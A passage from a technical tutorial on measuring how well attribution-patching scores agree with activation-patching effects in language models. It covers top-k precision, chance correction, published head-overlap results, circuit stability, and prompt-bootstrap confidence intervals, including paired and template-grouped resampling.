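A precision of 2/3 corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.50, and a precision of 0.95 corresponds to 0.90. *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* (2010), a review of methods for picking out informative genes, also lists the Dice–Sørensen index, 2|S ∩ T| / (|S| + |T|), which equals p when the sets have equal size.

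The conversion from precision to Jaccard index works for a single pair of lists but not for an average. If the precision is 1.0 on one prompt and 0.4 on another, the Jaccard indices are 1.0 and 0.25. Their mean is 0.625, but converting the mean precision of 0.7 gives 0.54. Because the conversion curve bends upwards, the converted mean never exceeds the mean of the Jaccard indices.

### Allowing for chance

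A method that selects k of N components at random will still find some of the right ones. The number of hits, X, follows the hypergeometric distribution,

P(X = x) = C(k, x) · C(N − k, k − x) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The expected number of hits is k²/N, so the expected precision is k/N. In a model with 144 heads, this chance level is 3.5 per cent at k = 5 and 13.9 per cent at k = 20. At k = 144, every method has a precision of 100 per cent.

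The same precision can be stronger evidence at one k than at another. One hit in five and four hits in twenty both give a precision of 20 per cent, but with 144 heads, a random selection does at least that well in 16 per cent of draws at k = 5 and in 29 per cent at k = 20.

The chance level also depends on the number of components. With ten heads, it is 30 per cent at k = 3. Adding 134 heads with no effect and a score of zero would leave Method 2's precision at 2/3 but lower the chance level to 2.1 per cent. Components that cannot have an effect, such as those at positions before the first altered word, make the chance level artificially low, which is another reason to remove them first.

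A standard correction subtracts the value expected by chance and divides by the distance from that value to the maximum. *Normalised clustering accuracy* (2022) gives this recipe for indices that compare clusterings. For top-k precision it yields

(p − k/N) / (1 − k/N),

which is 1 for perfect overlap, 0 on average for random selection, and negative for anything worse. Method 2's 2/3 becomes 0.52 among ten heads and 0.66 among 144. Researchers who select genes know the same quantity as Kuncheva's index, which *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021) writes as (rN − k²) / [k(N − k)], with r for the number of hits. According to *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024), it and the Jaccard index appear to be the most widely accepted measures for comparing top-k lists.

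Correcting for chance overlap can change which pairs of lists look similar. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compared several overlap measures on all 16,384 pairs of subsets that one can form from seven features. The only measure without a chance correction differed strongly from all the others.

Kuncheva proposed that a value above 0.5 indicates high stability. That rule concerns repeated selections by the same procedure on different samples of data, and there is no particular reason to adopt it for attribution. Random selection is also a very weak baseline. A gradient method ought to beat a ranking by how much each activation changes between the two prompts, which needs no gradient and may still do much better than chance.

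### What the count ignores

Top-k precision ignores order within the selected set. If Method 1 had scored C highest and A third, its top-3 precision would still be 1. The order doesn't matter if the analyst patches all three heads, but it does if the compute runs out after the first.

The count also treats a near-tie at the boundary as a full error. At k = 4, Method 1 selects J, with an effect of 0.01, instead of D, with an effect of 0.10. Its precision falls to 3/4, although it still captures 98 per cent of the effect. If fifty components have nearly equal effects and no others matter, a method that finds the fifty but cannot order them has an expected precision of 20 per cent at k = 10, although its captured effect is close to 1. Near-ties also make the reference set unstable, because a different sample of prompts can change which components belong to it.

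Captured effect handles both cases well, but it can hide missed heads when one effect is much larger than the rest. Suppose one head has an effect of 10 and the next four have effects of 0.5 each. At k = 5, a method that finds the first head and four heads with no effect captures 10/12 = 0.83 of the effect, but its precision is only 1/5. That list is good enough for identifying the model's main dependence, but it misses most of what is needed to reconstruct the mechanism. Reporting both figures shows that the method found most of the effect but few of the heads.

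Captured effect should be computed from the magnitudes of the effects, because otherwise a strongly negative head would lower the total even when the method was right to select it. Its chance level is k/N times the total effect of all components, divided by the total effect of the true top k. For the ten heads at k = 3 this is 0.3 × 4.36/4.00 = 0.33, so Method 2's 0.53 is not far above chance. Captured effect also sums effects from separate interventions, and patching the same heads together may change the output by a different amount.

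### Choosing k

The comparison between the two methods reverses between k = 3 and k = 4:

| k | Chance level | Precision, Method 1 | Precision, Method 2 | Captured effect, Method 1 | Captured effect, Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
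| 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

A supporter of Method 2 could accurately report that it beats Method 1 on top-5 precision, 1.00 to 0.60. At k = 6, Method 1 even falls below chance, because it ranks the weak heads in reverse order. Method 1's captured effect depends much less on k and never drops below 0.96. Method 2 still scores poorly on captured effect at small k, because it really does miss head A.

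It is best to fix k in advance, based on how the selected components will be used. If an analyst plans to study five heads by hand, k is 5. If the purpose is to find every head above some size, the reference effects may provide a natural boundary. In the example, the gap between C at 0.80 and D at 0.10 suggests k = 3, where no near-tie affects the result. Choosing k from the reference effects is legitimate as long as the analyst does it before looking at the scores. Otherwise, the analyst could use a gap to justify a k that was chosen because it gives a favorable result.

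An analyst may want to find a different number of components than they can measure. Someone who wants the three strongest heads but can patch four should count how many of those three are among the four highest scores. Method 2 then has a recall of 3/3 because A has the fourth-highest score, so one extra measurement makes up for the method's serious error. Top-3 precision doesn't show that A narrowly missed the top three, since it would be 2/3 even if A came last.

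Kramár and colleagues plotted this idea as a curve. They measured components in order of score and counted the forward passes needed to find the x components with the largest effects. A perfect order needs x passes. Leaving aside the compute used to get the scores, Method 1 finds the top three heads in three measurements but needs all ten to find the top four, because it ranks D last. Method 2 needs four measurements to find the top head, and those four measurements cover the whole top four.

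To summarise such a curve, Kramár and colleagues divided the compute needed at each point by the compute needed under a perfect order, then took a geometric mean with weights that fall as 1/x. For the ten heads, this gives 1.20 for Method 1 and 1.87 for Method 2. The measure suits attribution used as a filter. A plot of precision against k also shows every cut-off, and rank-biased overlap is one weighted average of that curve. Any such average still requires a choice of weights, which determine how much small values of k count.

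Average precision summarises a whole ranking for a fixed set of relevant components. It is the average of the precision values at each place in the list where a relevant component appears. If A, B and C are the relevant heads, Method 2 puts them in places 1, 2 and 4, where the precisions are 1, 1 and 3/4, so its average precision is 0.92. Stanford NLP describes the mean of this measure over many queries as especially stable, and precision at k as the least stable of the common measures.

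But average precision treats all relevant components as equally important. If Method 2 ranked A, the strongest head in the model, last among 144 heads, it would still have a high average precision of (1 + 1 + 3/144)/3 = 0.67.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) accounts for both the size of the effects and their order. Each selected component contributes a gain that depends on its true importance, divided by a discount that grows further down the list, and the total is divided by the total for a perfect list. With the effects themselves as gains, Method 2 has an NDCG of 0.56 at k = 3, close to its captured effect of 0.53. The usual formula from search engines sets the gain to 2 to the power of the importance, minus 1, which makes NDCG depend on the units, unlike captured effect. If the ten effects were changes in log probability measured in nats, Method 2 would score 0.43, and converting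 them to bits would lower this to 0.37.

### Head overlap in published results

Zhang and Wang measured overlap on two standard tasks and several models. For the Greater-Than task, they used 200 prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year. They ranked all attention heads by attribution patching, and again after a second-order correction that estimates the curvature the gradient leaves out. The table shows the overlap with the heads that have the largest activation-patching effects, with the chance levels and the chance-corrected values added:

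| Model | k | Chance level | Attribution patching | Same, corrected for chance | With second-order correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (144 heads) | 5 | 3.5% | 70.1% | 0.69 | 83.2% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 6.9% | 51.7% | 0.48 | 59.4% |
| GPT-2 | 20 | 13.9% | 49.1% | 0.41 | 53.8% |
| Pythia-410M (384 heads) | 5 | 1.3% | 76.0% | 0.76 | 79.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 10 | 2.6% | 63.4% | 0.62 | 64.8% |
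| Pythia-410M | 20 | 5.2% | 49.8% | 0.47 | 51.3% |

All the overlaps are well above chance. At k = 20 the two models have nearly equal overlaps, 49.1 and 49.8 per cent. Correcting for chance lowers both, but it lowers Pythia's less, to 0.47 compared with 0.41 for the other model. Pythia has more heads to choose from, so less overlap is expected by chance.

For GPT-2, the correction raises top-k precision by 13.1 percentage points at k = 5 (the figure Zhang and Wang quote in their main text), 7.7 at k = 10 and 4.7 at k = 20. However, the average number of correct heads it adds grows from 0.66 to 0.77 to 0.94. The gain is therefore somewhat less than one head at each cut-off, and it is a larger percentage at small k because fewer heads are counted.

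Two lists of five can overlap by 60 or 80 per cent but not by 70.1, so these figures must be averages, presumably over the 200 prompts. They therefore describe a typical prompt rather than the task as a whole.

Zhang and Wang resampled prompts to obtain confidence intervals for their error rates, but they report the ranking results for both tasks, including these overlaps, only as point estimates. If the gain varied across 200 independent prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, or one head in five, its standard error would be roughly 1.4 points. A 95 per cent interval would then exclude zero for the gain of 13.1 points. It would include zero for the gain from a single-step correction that needs less compute, which raised GPT-2's top-5 overlap from 70.1 to 72.5 per cent.

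Their own results also suggest caution about small differences. In a separate comparison on the same task and model, attribution patching has a top-5 overlap of 69.5 per cent instead of 70.1, and a top-10 overlap of 50.2 instead of 51.7. The single-step correction's gain of 0.7 points at k = 10 is smaller than the 1.5-point difference between the two comparisons at that k.

That separate comparison covers nine combinations of model and task:

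| Task | Model | Heads | Top-5 overlap | Top-10 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 | 144 | 87.6% | 93.2% |
| IOI | Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| IOI | Pythia-410M | 384 | 81.6% | 69.8% |
| IOI | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 77.6% | 86.2% |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 | 144 | 69.5% | 50.2% |
| Greater-Than | Pythia-410M | 384 | 74.3% | 62.0% |
| Factual completion | Pythia-410M | 384 | 31.3% | 29.8% |
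| Factual completion | Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 47.3% | 49.3% |
| Factual completion | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 46.2% | 40.0% |

The task affects top-k precision more than model size does. On factual completion, where the model has to supply a fact, attribution patching finds fewer than half of the top five heads in all three models. Chance cannot explain the differences between tasks, since the chance level is at most 7 per cent in every row. But the choice of k can change these differences considerably. In GPT-2, overlap is 18 points higher on IOI than on Greater-Than at k = 5, and 43 points higher at k = 10.

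Top-k overlap can also reveal weaknesses in a method that does well on other measures. GIM, which changes how gradients pass through certain layers, had lower overlap than plain attribution patching in 17 of the 18 comparisons, by up to 21.8 points. Yet in a different test on Pythia-410M, it had lower error than attribution patching on attention heads. Zhang and colleagues also found that lower error does not necessarily improve recall of the ten largest effects.

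For IOI in GPT-2, Zhang and Wang also report the overlap at four cut-offs on 50 prompts:

| k | Attribution patching | With one-step correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% (8 heads) | 90% (9 heads) |
| 15 | 93% (14 heads) | 100% (15 heads) |
| 20 | 95% (19 heads) | 100% (20 heads) |
| 26 | 96% (25 heads) | 100% (26 heads) |

These percentages all correspond to whole numbers of heads, which suggests that they come from a single ranking of scores pooled over the prompts. The top-10 overlap of 80 per cent is 13 points below the 93.2 per cent in the previous table for the same model and task. Overlap from a single list of ten must be a multiple of 10 per cent, so the 93.2 per cent is probably an average over prompts. If so, the choice between averaging overlaps and pooling scores changes the result by as much as the second-order correction did on Greater-Than.

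Most of the errors in the pooled ranking come from one head, L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4). Its measured effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching gives it a score of 0.174, too low by a factor of 4.4, which places it 27th. It is therefore missing from the top k at all four cut-offs, and at k = 15, 20 and 26 it is the only head missing.

The second-order correction raises L4H11's score to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. This puts it in the top 15 but not the top 10, so it accounts for all of the improvement at the three larger cut-offs, while a different head accounts for the improvement at k = 10. Uncorrected attribution patching has a 95 per cent overlap at k = 20, but the one head it misses, L4H11, has a larger effect than 13 of the 19 it finds. An analyst who patched heads in order of their uncorrected scores would need 27 measurements to find the seven strongest,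 compared with 12 after the correction and 144 without any scores.

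## Why resample prompts, and how is the interval computed?

L4H11 ranks seventh among GPT-2's heads by mean effect over 50 IOI prompts. Another 50 prompts would give slightly different means, and heads with similar effects could change rank. How often that happens depends on how much the effects vary from prompt to prompt.

Méloux and colleagues express this as the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the absolute mean. In GPT-2 Small, it was often near 0.5 for exact edge effects and above 1 for gradient scores. Suppose the effects of two edges vary independently across prompts, with true means of 1.00 and 0.90. Averaging over 50 prompts puts the two edges in the wrong order about 15 per cent of the time if the coefficient is 0.5, and about 30 per cent if it is 1.

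Gradient scores generally had smaller standard deviations than the exact effects, but their coefficient of variation was higher because their means were smaller by an even larger factor.

### Circuits from a hundred resampled datasets

Méloux and colleagues also tested whether this variation changes the circuits that researchers report. They used GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement (SVA), in which the model must continue with a singular or plural verb. They searched for circuits with EAP-IG, which scores edges with Integrated Gradients, computed in several steps between the corrupted and the clean prompt. It then builds a circuit from the highest-scoring edges.

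They drew 100 bootstrap datasets with replacement from the original prompts and repeated the whole search on each one. They also ran it on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits for eight of the nine combinations of model and task:

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
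| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| SVA | GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Mean | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The researchers did not paraphrase the SVA prompts, so the mean for paraphrased prompts covers only five combinations. Over those five, the mean is 0.43 for the bootstrap and 0.75 for the new datasets.

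Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Only GPT-2 Small on SVA meets this criterion. That result needs checking, because the circuits supposedly had zero divergence from the full model's output probabilities but gave a different answer from the model on 8 per cent of inputs.

A fixed threshold is also harder for small circuits to reach. Two 25-edge circuits that share all but one edge have a Jaccard index of 24/26 = 0.92, while two seven-edge circuits that share all but one have an index of 6/8 = 0.75, which is below the threshold. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuits had between 3 and 33 edges, depending on the task and settings. The index also counts every edge equally. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a core of strong edges could be stable even if weaker ones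 vary.

Bootstrap datasets gave less similar circuits than new ones, which is surprising because a mean over P prompts drawn with replacement from a sample varies almost exactly as much as a mean over P new prompts from the same population. Resampling by itself should therefore not reduce the overlap much below that of new datasets of the same size and variety. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than individual edges are to sampling noise. However, a difference in size or variety between the original and the generated datasets could produce the same gap. This is more plausible given the circuits' errors. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66 per cent of inputs, compared with 15 per cent for circuits from new datasets. The experiment is good evidence that circuits change with the data,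 but weak evidence that rewording prompts changes circuits less than resampling does.

Some of the instability comes from the scoring method. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. EAP-IG multiplies an edge's average gradient by the total change in its activation. Wu and colleagues instead multiplied the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step. Their circuits overlapped as much as or more than those from EAP-IG, even though the prompts were equally varied.

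### The computation

For an agreement statistic such as Spearman's correlation or top-k precision, the prompt bootstrap starts from the two tables of P prompt pairs and N components, one with reference effects and one with scores:

1. Draw P row numbers at random with replacement, so that some rows occur several times and others not at all.
2. Take these rows from both tables.
3. Average each column, with the same treatment of signs as in the original analysis.
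4. Rank the components again by mean score and by mean effect, select both top-k sets again, and compute the statistic.
5. Store the result and repeat at least 1,000 times.
6. Sort the stored values. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95 per cent interval.

Consider two heads, U and V, on four prompt pairs, with top-1 precision as the statistic:

| Prompt pair | Effect of U | Effect of V | Score of U | Score of V |
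|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

V has the larger mean effect but U has the larger mean score, so the precision is 0. If the first draw is rows 3, 1, 3 and 4, the mean effects become 0.775 for U and 0.575 for V, and the mean scores become 0.75 and 0.45. U then ranks first in both tables, so the precision is 1. A draw of rows 2, 4, 4 and 1 puts V first in both tables, which also gives a precision of 1.

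The analyst recomputes the true top head in each draw because the reference ranking is itself an estimate from the same four prompts. Keeping V as the true top head throughout would have counted the first draw as a miss. The analyst also uses the same rows in both tables, which preserves the tendency of scores and effects to rise and fall together across prompts. If the effects came from the first draw and the scores from the second, U would lead in the effects table and V in the scores table, even though the two tables agree within each draw.

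The bootstrap needs no new model runs because it reuses stored effects and scores. For 120 prompt pairs and 144 heads, 1,000 draws take about 35 million additions, which a laptop can do in seconds. Patching every head again for every draw would take about 17.5 million forward passes. If the intervention replaces an activation with its average over the dataset, the stored effects leave out a small part of the variation, because a different set of prompts would have a different average.

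If the statistic is the average of per-prompt correlations, the analyst computes each prompt's correlation once and resamples those P numbers. If it is a single correlation between mean scores and mean effects, the analyst must average and rank again in every draw.

### Percentile, basic and BCa intervals

The interval in step 6 is the percentile interval, which spans the middle 95 per cent of the bootstrap values. If the observed Spearman correlation is 0.90 and the middle 95 per cent of the bootstrap values run from 0.78 to 0.95, the interval is 0.78 to 0.95. It cannot extend beyond the possible range of the statistic, and squaring a positive correlation, for example, squares both ends of the interval.

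The basic interval rests on a different argument. If resampled values differ from the observed value in the same way as observed values differ from the true one, then a long tail below the observed value means that the true value could lie far above it. The basic interval therefore reflects the bootstrap percentiles around the observed statistic:

lower end = 2θ̂ − q₉₇.₅, upper end = 2θ̂ − q₂.₅,

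where θ̂ is the observed value and q is a percentile of the bootstrap values. In the example this gives 0.85 to 1.02, and no correlation can be 1.02. One remedy is to transform all values with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which stretches the scale near 1, then compute the basic interval and transform it back. The result is 0.80 to 0.96.

The BCa interval (bias-corrected and accelerated) uses the stored values directly, but chooses different percentiles. It takes the percentile at

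α′ = Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and z is −1.96 for the lower end and 1.96 for the upper end. The bias correction z₀ is the normal quantile of the share of bootstrap values below θ̂. If half of them are below it, z₀ is 0. The acceleration a allows for a standard error that changes with the true value. To estimate it, the analyst leaves out one prompt at a time, recomputes the statistic, and subtracts each result from the average of all of them. With these differences written as dᵢ, a = Σdᵢ³ / [6(Σdᵢ²)^1.5].

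If z₀ and a are both 0, the BCa interval is the percentile interval. If 60 per cent of the bootstrap values are below θ̂ and a is 0, then z₀ is 0.25, and the interval runs from the 7.3rd to the 99.3rd percentile. Only about seven of 1,000 draws lie above that upper end, so BCa intervals need more draws, perhaps 10,000. None of the three intervals is reliable when there are very few prompts or when resampling itself biases the statistic.

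The number of draws also matters when a study makes many comparisons. Zhang and colleagues tested 360 of them and divided the 5 per cent error rate among them, which leaves a probability of 0.00007 in each tail. With 20,000 draws, an average of only 1.4 fell outside each end of an interval, so one or two extreme draws determined each endpoint. They would have needed 1.44 million draws to have 100 in each tail.

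### Why the components stay fixed

The bootstrap resamples prompts because the claim is usually about unseen prompts. Resampling components instead would rarely make sense. For example, a study that scores all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small has no unseen heads to generalise to.

Resampling heads would also change the model under study. A sample of ten drawn with replacement from the ten heads A to J omits any given head 35 per cent of the time. Method 2's only serious error is on head A, so its agreement would look nearly perfect in about a third of the samples. The other samples would often include A twice, and the top three is not clearly defined when two of them are the same head.

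The standard p-value for a correlation, which some studies report across layers, has a similar problem. It doesn't show how far the correlation would move on new prompts. It is the probability of a correlation at least as strong if the components were independent draws from a population in which scores and effects are unrelated. With 144 heads, a Spearman correlation of 0.17 is significant at the 5 per cent level. With the 32,491 edges that Méloux and colleagues count in GPT-2 Small, a correlation of 0.011 is significant. For a given correlation, the p-value is the same whether the effects are averages over five prompts or five thousand.

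Components are also not independent. Later heads process the output of earlier ones, and many edges lie on the same path. Suppose 144 heads have a Spearman correlation of 0.15, which gives a p-value of 0.07. If we split each head into two halves with equal scores and equal effects, the correlation is still 0.15, but the p-value falls to 0.01 because there are now 288 components, even though the split adds no information.

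The bootstrap should sometimes resample components as well as prompts. For example, if an analyst measures 500 edges chosen at random from 32,491 and makes a claim about all 32,491, the choice of edges adds uncertainty.

### Prompts that belong together

The bootstrap treats the units it draws as independent, but prompts built from one template usually are not, because they differ only in names, nouns or numbers.

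Wu and colleagues found that the template can determine which edges matter. They took 1,000 prompts for the same task in different templates, scored the edges separately for each prompt, and compared the resulting circuits. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates formed two clear groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and hardly any between them. Averaging scores over both groups could therefore produce a circuit that the model doesn't use for any single prompt.

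The difference also appeared when the model ran with only one circuit active. One circuit came from "The senators like to watch television shows and" and the other from "The teachers the parent", which also calls for a verb. The circuits had 712 and 754 edges, and their Jaccard index was 0.13. On the second sentence, the intended verb form was more probable than the opposite form by 0.12 in the full model and by 0.07 with only that sentence's own circuit active. With only the first sentence's circuit active, the opposite form was more probable by 0.22.

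Some templates differ less than this. In models trained on code, Wu and colleagues found average overlaps between templates of 0.21 to 0.45, well above the 0.03 or so expected from random selection, with circuits that contained about 5.2 per cent of all edges. These circuits come from gradient scores rather than exact effects, but a bootstrap of an agreement statistic has to allow for variation in both.

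The remedy is to draw whole templates with replacement and include every prompt from each template drawn. Suppose there are four templates with 25 prompts each, and the per-prompt correlation is 0.8 for every prompt in the first template, 0.7 in the second, 0.5 in the third and 0.4 in the fourth. The mean correlation is 0.60. Its standard error is 0.016 when drawing 100 individual prompts but 0.079, five times as large, when drawing four templates. The extra 24 prompts per template add no information about how the correlation varies between templates.

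Real prompts within a template vary too, so the difference is usually smaller. With m prompts in each template, the variance of the mean is larger than for independent prompts by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)c,

where c is the correlation between two prompts from the same template. Wu and colleagues used 14 IOI templates, made from seven wordings with the two names in either order. With ten prompts per template and c = 0.5, the factor is 5.5, and 140 prompts are worth about 25 independent ones.

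These are 14 groups if reversing the names creates a new template, and seven otherwise. For IOI, Wu and colleagues treat the two orders as different templates, but for the code tasks they count both directions of a contrast as one. Putting prompts that might be related in the same group is safer, but it leaves fewer groups to draw from.

Shared templates are only one source of dependence. In the comparison of open and closed models discussed earlier, the 27,516 deletions came from 3,270 questions. Deletions from the same question share most of their text, so a bootstrap should resample questions and keep all the deletions from each question drawn. The 120 IOI pairs of Kramár and colleagues are harder to handle because each of the six names occurs in 60 pairs. Keeping pairs with a common name together would put all 120 in one group.

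Zhang and colleagues resampled groups of prompts. When two models received the same groups, each bootstrap sample used the same groups for both. They also resampled within strata, the planned categories of prompts. Half of their IOI groups resembled the prompts they had used to fit their method, and half used other templates and names. Resampling each half separately prevents their proportions from varying by chance, as they would if all the groups were drawn from a single list.

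### Comparing two methods on the same prompts

A common mistake is to compute a separate interval for each method and conclude that there is no difference if the intervals overlap. Suppose two methods have the following correlations with the reference effects on five prompts:

| Prompt | Method 1 | Method 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
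| 4 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Mean | 0.600 | 0.658 | 0.058 |
| Standard error | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.006 |

These methods are unrelated to the two that scored the ten heads. The standard errors are sample standard deviations divided by the square root of 5. Each mean has a standard error of about 0.1, almost twice the difference of 0.058 between the means. If the two columns came from separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.106² + 0.100²) = 0.146, and a difference of 0.058 could easily be due to chance.

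But both methods find prompt 2 hard and prompt 5 easy. Subtracting within each prompt removes this shared variation, which leaves differences between 0.04 and 0.07 and a standard error of 0.006. In general,

Var(D) = Var(M₁) + Var(M₂) − 2Cov(M₁, M₂),

where M₁ and M₂ are the two means and D is their difference. The covariance is large here because the two columns have a correlation above 0.999.

For each resample, a paired bootstrap draws one set of prompts, computes both methods' results on it and stores the difference. If it draws prompts 2, 2, 4, 1 and 4, the means are 0.420 for Method 1 and 0.488 for Method 2, a difference of 0.068. If it draws 5, 3, 5, 1 and 5, they are 0.810 and 0.856, a difference of 0.046. Using the second draw for Method 1 and the first for Method 2 would give a difference of −0.322, almost entirely because the methods were scored on different prompts. No paired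 draw can give a negative difference here, because Method 2 scores higher on all five prompts.

Five prompts are enough to show the arithmetic but too few to establish that Method 2 is better. Even when all five differences are positive, a sign test, which only counts how many are positive, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.06.

Pairing helps less if the methods have trouble with different prompts, and if their results are negatively correlated, the paired interval is wider than the unpaired one. The paired interval is still the right one, because both methods ran on the same prompts. Pairing also works for top-k precision or the correlation of averages, where there may be no per-prompt values to subtract. The analyst recomputes the statistic for each method from the same resampled rows and stores the difference.

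Zhang and Wang used paired bootstraps with 1,000 draws to compare ways of correcting attribution patching. On 280 IOI prompts in Pythia-410M, their five-step second-order correction had an average error of 18.0 per cent on the five strongest heads, 0.44 percentage points lower than Integrated Gradients with 35 steps (p = 0.022). In a separate check, their estimates of how much the correction reduces error stabilised after about 10 to 15 prompts. A small set may therefore be enough to estimate a large improvement over plain attribution patching, but detecting a difference of less than half a point between two good corrections takes many more prompts and a paired comparison.

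Some studies compare methods by the ratio of their errors. Zhang and colleagues report that on IOI in Gemma-2-9B, their correction reduced error by 17.4 per cent compared with using the same running time for more measurements. The bootstrap interval, from resampling 100 groups of prompts, was 14.7 to 20.1 per cent. For each draw, they recomputed both mean errors on the same groups and took the ratio, so the interval reflects uncertainty in both the baseline and the new method.

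### What the interval does not cover

A prompt bootstrap changes the mix of prompts between draws and keeps the rest of the analysis fixed, so the interval reflects only variation from the choice of prompts.

The model is one such constant. Training the same architecture from a different random seed could produce heads with different roles, and testing the original model on more prompts can't show how much the agreement would change. An interval for a claim about an architecture or a training method requires resampling over several trained models.

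Resampling prompts also doesn't account for the choice of corruption. Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the input of GPT-2 Small at nine strengths, from 0.01 to 5, instead of using a fixed corrupted prompt. The circuits changed with the strength of the noise, and their overlap varied most at a strength of about 0.2. Researchers who always use the same corruption will get a narrow interval around an agreement that may hold only for that corruption. The same is true of the output metric. Switching from the logit difference to the log probability of the right word changes both the scores and the reference effects, and neither table is enough to predict the result.

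The attribution method's settings can matter as much. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG that averaged scores and replaced activations differently produced circuits with a Jaccard index of only 0.086. The circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared three, yet their errors were nearly equal, at 0.20 and 0.19. The difference in size explains part of the low overlap, since the index would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

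An analyst who fits a correction before the comparison should also state whether the bootstrap refits it in each draw. Zhang and colleagues kept their fitted corrections fixed, so their intervals apply to those corrections on new prompts and do not include the variation from fitting them on different calibration prompts.

New kinds of prompts are the hardest omission to deal with. Resampling 14 IOI templates can show how much the result depends on those 14, but it doesn't add any new ones. The interval is still a reasonable guide if the other templates people might use resemble the 14. But for SVA in GPT-2 Small, an analyst who happened to sample only one of the two groups of templates would get a narrow interval and no sign that the other group existed.

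The analyst can repeat the whole bootstrap for each reasonable choice of corruption, metric and settings, and report the intervals side by side. Combining them into a single interval would require assigning a probability to each choice, and there is usually no population of corruptions or metrics to sample from.

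## When do bootstrap intervals mislead?

A bootstrap over prompts covers only the variation that comes from the choice of prompts, and its interval can be wrong even for that. Much of the problem is that ranks and top-k sets change abruptly when two nearly tied components swap order.

Suppose one head has a mean effect of 0.80 over 50 prompts and another has 0.75. Both have a standard deviation of 0.4 across prompts, and they vary independently. The difference of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.4 × √(2/50) = 0.08, so the weaker head ranks higher in about 27 per cent of resamples. With the same means and 500 prompts, the standard error is 0.025 and the heads swap in about 2 per cent. Swaps are rarer if the two effects are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 and 50 prompts, the heads swap in 19 per cent of resamples.

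Swapping two neighbouring heads in a ranking can lower top-k precision substantially while barely changing Spearman's correlation. Suppose scores and effects rank 144 heads identically, and then the heads in fifth and sixth place swap in one of the lists. Spearman's correlation falls by 0.000004, while top-5 precision falls from 1.0 to 0.8. A small change in the number of prompts can also abruptly change the interval for top-5 precision. If this is the only swap that ever occurs, it happens in 2.4 per cent of resamples with 500 prompts, just too few to affect the 2.5th percentile, so the interval is 1.0 to 1.0. With 480 prompts it happens in 2.6 per cent, and the interval is 0.8 to 1.0.

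### Ties that more prompts do not resolve

The 27 per cent is also the chance that a new set of 50 prompts reverses the order of the heads, if 0.80 and 0.75 are their true means. But an analyst has only one sample, whose means will differ from the true ones, and resampling adds further sampling error. If the observed difference is one standard error too large, at 0.13, the weaker head leads in only 5 per cent of resamples, and if it is one standard error too small, at −0.03, the weaker head leads in 65 per cent.

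For most statistics this problem disappears as the sample grows, but Hall and Miller (2009) proved in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* that it persists for the ranks of tied items. If two heads have equal true effects, each should lead half the time. Instead, the share of resamples in which a given head leads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100 per cent, whether there are 50 prompts or 50,000. More prompts shrink the accidental gap between the two sample means, but they shrink the resampling noise by the same factor. Statisticians call such a bootstrap inconsistent, because its estimate of a distribution doesn't converge to the right one.

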